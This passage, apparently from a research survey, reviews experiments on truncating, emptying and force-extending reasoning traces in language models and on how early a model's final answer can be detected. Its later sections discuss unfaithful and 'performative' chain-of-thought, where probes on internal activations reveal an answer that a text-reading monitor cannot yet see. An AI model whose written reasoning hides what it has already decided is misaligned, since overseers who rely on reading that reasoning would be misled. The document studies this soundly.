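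At 2,048 tokens, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. In a less tightly controlled comparison at 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, the concise instruction lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.1 and 2.7 points. It made no clear difference on GPQA at any budget. Asking for brevity may therefore help users with a tight deadline but slightly reduce accuracy for those who can wait.

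Carlon and colleagues then tested effort settings in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. For each question, they cut the high-effort trace to the length of the completed low- or medium-effort trace and compared the answers. The completed lower-effort trace scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, where low effort scored 75.5% and the cut high-effort trace 49.2%. In a separate set of runs, the same model scored 48.4% with no trace, so the opening of a high-effort trace had added almost nothing to its accuracy.

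This comparison favors lower effort because it stops each pair when the lower-effort run is ready. Cutting every run at 512 tokens gives lower effort a smaller lead, between 2.8 and 19.0 points. Of the 19.0-point lead for gpt-oss-120b at low effort on GPQA, 15.8 points came from questions that only the low-effort run had finished, and 3.2 came from questions on which both runs were still reasoning. Across all eight comparisons, questions on which both were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points.

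Under a tight token cap, lower reasoning effort is more accurate mostly because the model is more likely to finish, and only slightly because its unfinished traces are better. In gpt-oss-20b, the first 256 tokens of high-effort traces contain fewer digits and arithmetic signs than those of lower-effort traces and more mentions of alternative approaches, which may be why high-effort traces are of so little use when cut early. High effort can be more accurate if the run is allowed to finish.

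### Cut traces that score below no trace

On the multiple-choice tests, a trace cut at 512 tokens was better than none for all five models that Carlon and colleagues tested. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, report the opposite for several commercial-scale models on harder problems. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, and used the prompt to restrict each model to one of five formats:

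- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- computer code only
- comments in plain language, without code
- code and comments together
- the final answer alone

Researchers measured how many tokens each model used without a limit in each response format, including step-by-step reasoning and giving only the answer. They then limited the models to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number on problems from AIME, the high-school mathematics contest. With a 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to give only the answer. With a 30% limit, it solved 7% and 47%. Gemini solved 17% with its reasoning cut to a tenth of its length and 67% when it gave only the answer.

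Grok was the exception, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with seven-tenths. At the 10% limit, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek solved no problems in the formats that included reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, where each problem is worth about three percentage points, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished trace misleads the model because it contains quantities that the model has introduced but not yet worked out. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that a model that reaches the token limit while reasoning may return no answer, which also counts as wrong. They describe no step that closes the trace and asks for an answer, and they don't report how often answers were missing. An answer-only reply is short, so it is much more likely to fit within the limit.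 The models may also have reasoned when told to give only the answer, since nothing but the prompt prevented it.

The differences between formats are open to a similar doubt. At the 30% limit, Gemini solved 43% of the problems with code and none with comments. At the 50% limit, it solved 47% with code and still none with comments. Su and colleagues propose that code withstands truncation better because half a program still conveys its purpose, while an argument cut in half may lack its conclusion. But they also ran the code to get the answer, so the computer did the arithmetic that a model reasoning in words has to write out. Combining code and comments never gave the best score. At the 30% limit, for example, Grok scored 90% with either one alone and 80% with both.

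*Broken Chains* shows that a commercial model can do worse under a hard token cap than with reasoning turned off, which is useful for customers to know. To show that partial reasoning misleads a model, an experimenter would have to force an answer from every truncated trace and compare it with an answer forced from an empty trace.

### Leaving the trace empty

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a reasoning model doesn't write a reasoning trace. In their method, called NoThinking, they filled in the trace with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, closed it, and let the model continue. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

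Despite its name, NoThinking still has the model write a step-by-step solution in its answer. It omits only the long exploratory part, in which the model tries approaches, re-examines them and backtracks. With no limit on length, NoThinking used between a half and a fifth of the usual tokens. It matched the accuracy of full reasoning on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, but did worse on a single attempt at most of the contest mathematics and programming problems.

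On mathematics, a tight cap reversed the order. Ma and colleagues stopped both kinds of run at the same total length and forced an answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another high-school contest, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary reasoning 28.9%. NoThinking kept its lead up to roughly 3,000 tokens, but ordinary reasoning was ahead by about 3,500. The likely cause is that a direct solution is often complete after 700 tokens, while an exploratory trace has barely started. Carlon and colleagues identified the same cause for effort settings.

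Programming problems from LiveCodeBench were an exception, with ordinary reasoning doing better even on a small budget. Ma and colleagues point out that leaving the reasoning trace empty hardly reduced the number of tokens on these problems. The model presumably wrote out its working in the answer instead.

Later experiments limit how far this result generalizes. When Carlon and colleagues emptied Qwen3-14B's reasoning trace and also prevented it from writing out a solution, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 76.8% to 50.4%. NoThinking therefore depends on the solution written in the answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of answer after an empty trace. They tested six models on AIME contest mathematics, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

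Even the best possible choice between an empty and a full trace for each question, made with the scores already known, needed 71.4% of the usual reasoning tokens to match the accuracy of full traces. The questions on which the trace helped therefore accounted for most of the tokens.

### Rules that choose when to stop

A fixed cap stops reasoning at the same point on easy and hard questions. Early-exit rules instead stop each run when a signal suggests that more reasoning will not help. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEER, which waits until the model is about to turn to a new line of thought and then has it write a trial answer. If the model assigns that answer a high enough probability, DEER ends the reasoning. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a rule that ends the reasoning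 when successive trial answers agree.

Other stopping rules don't use trial answers. *SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's own signal that it is ready to move from reasoning to answering, and ends the trace when that signal appears. The shortcut decoding in *Think Faster Than Words* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier applied to the model's internal activations with a measure of the model's uncertainty at each step.

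| Rule | Reported by | Tokens saved | Accuracy compared with full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | Yang and colleagues | 19% to 80% | 0.3 to 5.0 points higher |
| Answer convergence | Liu and Wang | over 40% on general-knowledge questions | higher on those, little or no loss elsewhere |
| SyncThink | Li and colleagues | 69% (2,141 to 656 tokens) | 62.0%, up from 61.2% |
| Shortcut decoding | Liu and colleagues | about 35% | about the same |

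The rows are not a ranking, because each group used its own models and questions.

Guan and colleagues estimated how many reasoning tokens a perfect stopping rule could save. If someone who already knew the scores set the best cap for each question, the models would need 35.0% of their usual reasoning tokens to match the accuracy of full traces. If the stopping point could also differ between runs on the same question, they would need 14.2%. With enough tokens, such a rule would reach about 81% accuracy, compared with 72% for full traces.

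These figures are upper limits, and they are probably too high. They are based on 16 trial answers at each cut, and picking the best of many noisy measurements overstates how good it is. They also exclude the tokens in the answer, which could be up to 4,096 tokens long. All three published methods that Guan and colleagues adapted and tested fell short of the corresponding ideal.

Zhou and colleagues are more pessimistic. They applied stopping rules to saved reasoning traces from two small DeepSeek models, taking a trial answer of at most 48 tokens every 512 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, stopping when the trial answers agreed reduced the average length from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. None of the 44 rule variants they tried on this model improved accuracy while saving tokens. A perfect rule, with access to the correct answers, would have saved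 39% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

The short trial answers may partly explain the conflict with the published savings. In Koh and colleagues' tests of DEER, one model seems to have used its answer to make up for missing reasoning, and 48 tokens are too few for that.

Agreement between trial answers is also weak evidence that an answer is right. If a model answers 24 to the pens problem at two cuts in a row, before it has done the subtraction, the rule accepts a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into traces at 90 points where the model already had the right answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time and usually matched the planted answer. When the model was left to continue, 93.6% of its final answers were right, so a rule that stopped just after the false correction would have kept errors that the model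 usually went on to fix.

High confidence may indicate that a model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Carlon and colleagues found that when the gpt-oss models finished reasoning at low or medium effort and answered wrongly, they gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in at least 80% of cases. Wrong answers forced from unfinished high-effort traces were that extreme in at most a quarter of cases.

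### Flat and steep curves by type of task

If accuracy stays flat while the actual length of the trace falls, the model did not need the removed text to reach the same score. Tests by Zhai and colleagues suggest that this often happens with grade-school problems. The removed text may have repeated steps already on the page or contained steps the model could do internally, and flat accuracy doesn't show which. Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays the same.

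If accuracy rises steeply with the token limit, the longer trace contained something the model could not replace when forced to answer. This inference is most convincing on open-ended mathematics, where a guess is almost never right. Carlon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, set to high effort, correctly answered 26.9% of the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH-2 when stopped at 512 tokens, 41.0% at 2,048 and 52.7% at 4,096. The additional text contributed to the solutions, though we can't tell from these scores which steps mattered.

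A steep accuracy curve can also overstate how much useful reasoning was missing from the cut traces. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports that a different model answering from the cut traces scored 11.5 points above the original model's forced answers at 500 tokens and 5.3 points above them at 4,000. The second model may have known more of the answers already, or the cut traces may have contained useful steps that the original model failed to turn into an answer when interrupted.

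The same model's accuracy curve can be steep on one task and nearly flat on another. For each trace, Guan and colleagues found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, then measured how much text came after it and how much accuracy had fallen by the end of the trace.

| Problems | Reasoning tokens after the best cut | Fall in accuracy by the end of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
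| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

On MATH-500, most of the trace came after accuracy had stopped rising, and this later text lowered accuracy only slightly. The small drop agrees well with the gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points that a perfect stopping rule produced for Zhou and colleagues' two models on the same benchmark. A user could cut much of the later text if a rule could identify where to stop.

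The large fall on GPQA is harder to interpret because each question has only four options. A model that has not settled on an answer will favor the right one at some cutoff points by luck, and a search for the best cutoff will select those points. A right answer from a short trace on a multiple-choice test therefore does not show that the model had worked out the solution.

Answers to programming problems are long, so a model can work through the problem while writing the answer. The same is true of formal proofs, which may be why NoThinking did so well on them. If accuracy on such tasks stays flat when the reasoning trace is cut short, the model can do without the trace, but it may still have written the necessary steps in the answer.

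## Does forcing a model to reason longer improve its answers?

Forcing a model to continue reasoning once or twice can raise its accuracy by a few percentage points, mostly on easier math problems. Forcing it to continue more times tends to produce repetition and often makes small models change right answers to wrong ones.

Budget forcing can extend a model's reasoning: the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker and adds "Wait". In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and correctly answered three.

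### The gain in s1

On AIME 2024, repeatedly extending s1-32B's reasoning raised its accuracy from 50% to 57%. The gain had flattened by six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often led to repetitive loops. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more solved problems, 17 instead of 15.

Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the marker twice and compared different added words.

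| Added text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem when its reasoning was extended with "Wait" than with "Hmm", and the two words tied on the other two sets. When it was made to continue with no word added, it solved 14 fewer MATH-500 problems than it did without an extension, so extra length alone did not help.

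The best word may depend on how a model learned to reason. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 14 models started writing "wait" after training on other models' reasoning traces, but only one of 18 did after reinforcement learning alone. Those 18 models still improved by a median of 42.9 points on MATH-500, so a model can become much better at mathematics without using the word. These results don't show whether "Wait" works as a cue for such models.

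Two extra problems are also weak evidence of a general improvement. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, estimate the variance of a benchmark score as

p(1 − p) / (Q · k)

where p is the accuracy, Q is the number of problems and k is the number of attempts at each. For one attempt at 30 problems and an accuracy of 50%, this gives a standard deviation of about 9 points. The s1 comparison is less noisy than that, because each extended trace begins with the original one, but the result still depends on very few answers.

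Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, went through s1's published outputs problem by problem. Most answers never changed. When a second "Wait" was added, the model gained one correct answer and lost another. Beyond four, the score went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Wu points out that a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

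### Accuracy after many extensions

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested extension on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one procedure, they added "Wait" a set number of times. Accuracy rose at first and then fell for every model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. These are the results for the smallest model on GSM8K:

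| | Ordinary trace | Best length | Longest traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 385 | 1,100 | 15,980 |
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 87.3% | 70.3% |

In the other procedure, the researchers kept adding "Wait" until the trace reached an exact length, between 256 and 16,384 tokens, and then ended it. Accuracy fell as the length increased, but this procedure truncates reasoning as well as extending it. For example, one model asked to simplify √242 found the right answer, 11√2, but was cut off at 2,048 tokens while factoring 242 again. The trace ended just after "242 = 2 *", and the model answered 2.

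Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. They imagine the answers as points on a line, scattered around an average with variance σ². The reward is highest at the right answer, a distance d from that average, and falls off around it with variance σ_r². The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ²)) · exp( −d² / (2(σ_r² + σ²)) )

This increases with σ² until σ_r² + σ² = d², then decreases. Similarly, an archer who always hits the same spot beside the target would score better with a slightly unsteady hand and worse with a very unsteady one. On this account, the early gain is an illusion, because the model's answers are centered no closer to the correct one.

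To test this, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured the entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. This fits the later fall in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the early gain was an illusion. The formula gives credit for near misses, while GSM8K counts only exact answers, and random scatter around a wrong number seldom lands on the right one. The early gain amounts to about 67 of 1,320 problems. Real corrections would also raise the entropy if the model made them in only some samples.

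Ghosal and colleagues spent a similar budget of about 16,000 tokens on several independent traces and took the most common answer. This raised the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy by about 10 points, whereas forced extension lowered it by about 12.

Aghajohari and colleagues gave three DeepSeek models a budget of 32,000 tokens. Whenever a model finished early, they cut its output at the first end marker, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to 20 times. The table shows accuracy without and with forcing, averaged over 128 attempts at each problem.

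| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% | 33.9% → 33.4% | 19.2% → 17.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% | 50.7% → 47.8% | 37.9% → 36.6% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.8% | 51.5% → 51.9% |

They report that forcing did worse in almost all cases and conclude that it does not suit models of this kind. Accuracy fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, but eight of those nine were in the two smaller models. The largest model improved slightly on three of the four tests. Wu tested a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on AIME 2024, with only two extensions, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The harm therefore seems to depend on model size as well as the number of extensions.

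### A learned alternative to "Wait"

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, trained a new token to replace "Wait" in the same three models that Ghosal and colleagues used. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. Ringel and colleagues started with the numbers for "Wait" and adjusted them using reinforcement learning, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for writing it in the required format.

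The table lists accuracy with no extension, with "Wait" and with the learned token, in that order. Each run had up to three forced continuations and 9,216 tokens for reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K (corrected version) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 78.1%, 80.1%, 83.7% | 79.9%, 81.2%, 82.5% | 23.9%, 23.9%, 24.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.8%, 91.7%, 94.9% | 89.4%, 92.2%, 92.9% | 46.1%, 47.2%, 46.8% |
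| Llama, 8 billion | 78.4%, 84.9%, 93.8% | 79.6%, 86.0%, 90.0% | 35.7%, 38.4%, 41.3% |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, "Wait" helped all three models, and the learned token helped more. An explicit instruction to critique the previous step and try again instead lowered the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy to 76.1%.

The small effect on AIME may come from the token limit. In Aghajohari and colleagues' test, the smallest model used about 17,000 tokens per AIME problem without forcing. With a limit of 9,216, many traces probably reached the limit before the model finished reasoning, so forcing could not extend them.

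Part of the learned token's apparent gain came from formatting. Ringel and colleagues first graded answers with a program that looked for the required format, then used a language model to check any answers the program couldn't parse. With the program alone, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%, and the learned token raised it to 80.9%. With the second check, "Wait" raised accuracy instead, and the learned token's lead over the ordinary traces shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6.

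### Other kinds of task

On a set of logic and common-sense questions from BIG-Bench Hard, adding "Wait" raised the accuracy of Ringel and colleagues' three models by about two to three points. Results on science questions are mixed. *s1* reports a gain of four GPQA questions, but *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that forcing a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to reason longer lowered its score on FrontierScience, though it gave modest gains in mathematics. That model's answers rarely changed after the first few continuations, and later continuations became very repetitive.

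In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) added a single "wait" to the traces of eight models. They scored the translations with four automatic measures under two token budgets, which gave 64 comparisons. The traces often grew by 100 to 200 tokens, but 55 of the 64 scores fell. They take this as a sign that a model's own stopping point is meaningful.

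Extra reasoning helped when the model had a draft to work on. Li, Ji and Tiedemann gave Qwen3 models their own first translations to revise. Without reasoning, models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters often failed to improve their drafts or made them worse, but with 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning they consistently improved them. Asking for a revision gives the model a specific task, whereas "Wait" only makes it continue.

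### Corrections, repetitions and reversals

The added text can correct an error, repeat what the model has already settled, or overturn a right answer. Overall accuracy shows only the difference between corrections and reversals:

change in accuracy = share of answers that go from wrong to right − share that go from right to wrong

Ringel and colleagues describe a problem about a farmer who sells 252 eggs a day at $2 per dozen. The smallest model first calculated weekly earnings of $7,938, but after the learned token it tried again and reached the right answer, $294. Aghajohari and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model first gave the correct answer, 113, and repeated it after two forced continuations. In the third, it reopened parts of the problem it had already solved and ended with 15.

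Counts of how many answers become right and how many become wrong are more informative than single examples. On GSM8K, Ringel and colleagues found that 7% of the smallest model's answers were wrong in the ordinary run but right with the learned token, while 2% were right in the ordinary run but wrong with the token. On AIME 2024, both figures were 9%, so accuracy stayed the same.

The added reasoning may not have caused all of those changes, because two ordinary runs of a model can also give different answers. With two continuations and a budget of 8,192 tokens, 1% of AIME 2024 answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. With 9,216 tokens, both figures were 8%. The extra 1,024 tokens are unlikely to explain the increase. Experimenters can avoid this problem by extending a saved trace and comparing the answers before and after, or measure how often two unextended runs disagree.

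A model forced to continue can repeat both its answer and its wording. When Wu added "Wait" to the finished responses of DeepSeek-V3, 85% of its answers stayed the same after the first "Wait" and 98% after the second. In 87% of cases, the response after the second "Wait" matched the response after the first word for word, even though such responses often began with a statement about checking the work again. Sampling with more randomness reduced the copying but also lowered the accuracy of most models.

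The timing of a forced "Wait" may explain why it so often leads to repetition. *Oops, Wait* (2026) groups the "waits" that models write unprompted by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump usually develop or reconsider the reasoning, and those after it mostly check or restate the result. A forced "Wait" comes when the model is about to stop, which will usually be after the jump.

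Reversals seem to be rarer when a model continues on its own. Zhou and colleagues found that models reasoning unforced abandoned a correct answer in only 1% to 4% of cases, and *VERS* (2026) reports that closing the trace once the answer had settled lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. In Ghosal and colleagues' GSM8K test, by contrast, accuracy fell by 17 points between the best length and the longest traces, so at least 17% of answers must have changed from right to wrong.

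### What an extension shows about the original trace

If forcing a model to keep reasoning corrects more answers than random variation between runs can explain, the original traces were missing a step that those answers needed, such as a check. The model can't have completed that step internally and used the result, because its first answer would then have been right.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes traces that had probably lost such checks. When the prompt contained a long input, two models wrote shorter traces, with fewer signs of checking their own work. The experimenters added "Wait, let's check everything again" to these traces for olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose for both models, and rose further when the long input was removed before the model continued. Because the gain from adding the same words to the same trace depended on whether the long input was still present,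 its size does not measure how much the model left out.

The original trace may be incomplete even if longer reasoning does not improve accuracy. In the pens problem, a model that wrote only "72" and "19" might confirm both numbers after "Wait" and answer 19 again without writing the missing 57.

Adding "Wait" may also fail to bring out reasoning that the original trace lacks. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning and stopped every response at about 4,000 tokens. When they later allowed 64,000 tokens on AIME problems, the trained model used about 5,000 on average, while the original model used about 27,000. The trained model's accuracy was 30 points lower.

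Zavidnyi and colleagues then removed the trained model's answers and added "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote roughly 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its accuracy did not change on AIME but rose 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. The original model's results show that longer reasoning could have solved many more of the AIME problems, but adding "Wait" did not restore that reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training had changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped.

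## How early in its reasoning can a model already give its final answer?

On easy multiple-choice questions, a model can often give its final answer before writing any reasoning. On harder problems, the answer tends to settle later, after about an eighth of the trace in some models and two-thirds in others. These estimates depend on what researchers count as settled, because a model may first reach the right answer long before it last changes its answer.

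### Short traces cut after every sentence

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran truncation tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant that reasoned step by step when prompted to. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The traces averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut each one before the first sentence and after every sentence. At each cut, they asked for the single most likely answer and checked whether it matched the answer after the full trace.

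To get one number for each set of questions, they plotted the match rate against the share of the trace that the model received, and measured the area over the curve, or AOC:

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

Here m(x) is the match rate when the model receives a share x of the trace. Suppose the match rate for four-sentence traces is 40% with no sentences, 50% with one, 60% with two, 80% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.65, so the AOC is 0.35. If the model always gave the same final answer, even with no trace, the AOC would be 0. Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each trace length and weighted the results by how common each length was.

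| Questions | AOC, cut traces | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 4.4 |
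| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the last three sets in the table. On those three sets, the model could nearly always have given its final answer straight away.

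Lanham and colleagues found little connection between the AOC and the accuracy gained from reasoning. The two correlate at about 0.7 across all eight sets, but only because of AQuA. Without it, the correlation is about −0.1. On HellaSwag, for example, reasoning changed a fair number of answers but lowered accuracy overall.

As another check, the researchers left the trace in place but had a second language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake. The assistant then continued the trace from there and answered. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the assistant multiplied the two and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. In the altered trace, 20% replaced 24%, and the result was 6%. The assistant chose 4.67% from the options, which did not include 6%.

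The eight sets ranked in almost the same order with added mistakes as with cuts, but the mistakes gave a higher AOC on every set. On ARC Easy, it was 0.07 with mistakes and 0.02 with cuts. A model may therefore be able to answer without its trace and still go wrong when the trace contains an error. Chance probably explains some of the difference too, because the assistant wrote a new continuation after each mistake.

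Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gives the same answer with no reasoning as with a full trace, which takes less compute to measure. They tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, and on six it did so more often than any other size. The smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, so they may have been unable to use it.

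Lanham and colleagues varied difficulty directly by giving models addition problems with two to sixteen numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that a user who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, particularly for easy tasks.

### The objection that the measure tracks accuracy

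Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of sizes on three families of open models. They pointed out that a weak model may give the same answer twice because it has a favorite letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and asked each question again without reasoning:

normalized score = U / N

U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. N is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the shuffle, without reasoning in either case.

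Suppose two models both have a U of 0.9, so they are equally independent of their reasoning by the uncorrected measure. One of them nearly always picks "A", so its N is also about 0.9 and its normalized score is 1. The other picks the correct answer even after the options are reordered. With four options, it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25 and its normalized score is 3.6.

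The correction removed most of the high scores among the smallest models. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the dip at medium size that Lanham and colleagues had reported became much shallower. Their other finding held up better, since larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often by either measure. However, the turning point was at about one billion parameters in Pythia rather than 13 billion, and in Llama 2 it seemed to lie below seven billion, the smallest size available.

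Bentham and colleagues then compared the normalized scores with accuracy and found that accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected measure. They doubt that a model's reasoning becomes less faithful just because the model gets more answers right, so they advise against using the measure as a test of faithfulness. A large model may simply have information in its weights that a small model has to write out.

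Some of that correlation comes from the correction. A model that is accurate without reasoning will usually change its letter when the right answer moves, which lowers N and raises the score. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, and it also applies to the eight-task comparison. Except for TruthfulQA, ranking the sets in the table above by AOC puts them in order of the assistant's accuracy without reasoning. If a model already gets 96% of the questions right, reasoning can correct few of its answers.

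Lanham and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They acknowledged in their original paper that they had no independent way to find out how the model actually reached its answers, so they could not verify their measures.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) later tested such measures on traces that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. It scored each measure by how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as high as any of the purpose-built measures. A standard measure based on removing steps, which is closely related to the truncation test, did worse than chance. A language model that read and judged the traces did best, at 0.782.

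An early answer is good evidence that the model could have answered at that point, but it reveals little about whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

### Probes, forced answers and a reader of the text

Reasoning models write hundreds of sentences where the 2023 assistant wrote four, so they have much more room to continue after the answer has become available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. They tried to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its trace in three ways:

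- with a probe, a small classifier that they had trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations
- with a forced answer, by cutting the trace and having the model choose an option at once
- with a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if the text had not settled on one

All the questions had four options. The probe was trained to predict the letter the model eventually chose, so accuracy here means how often the probe's prediction matched that choice. The probe used the activations for the whole trace so far and learned which tokens to weight. Simpler probes that used a single token did little better than chance.

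On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the first steps of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer is already available internally.

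They measured this by comparing how fast each method improved over the course of the trace:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

The length of the trace counts as 1. As a simplified example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 100%, and the monitor's from 10% to 100%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. If both rise from 30% to 100%, the score is 0.

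| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score would also be 0 if the monitor stayed behind by a constant amount, so it has to be read together with the accuracy curves. On GPQA the three curves start close together, so R1's low scores suggest that the text kept pace with the answer. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker in gpt-oss-120b, whose GPQA scores are about half its MMLU scores.

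One of R1's MMLU traces illustrates the gap. On a question about what the term "New World Order" had meant, the probe gave option B more than 90% from the first step. But R1 first wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The monitor could not have identified the answer from that text because it did not yet indicate a choice.

Boppana and colleagues also trained probes for smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was near chance at the start of an MMLU trace and improved sharply only in the second half. The probe for the full R1 reached high accuracy almost at once. Results for the three models between 7 and 32 billion parameters were hard to tell apart. This broadly agrees with the 2023 result that larger models depend less on their written reasoning for a given question.

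### Backtracking and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues checked whether traces that double back are also ones in which the probe is less confident of the answer. They had the monitor label reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking as turning points in R1's MMLU traces. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the rest.

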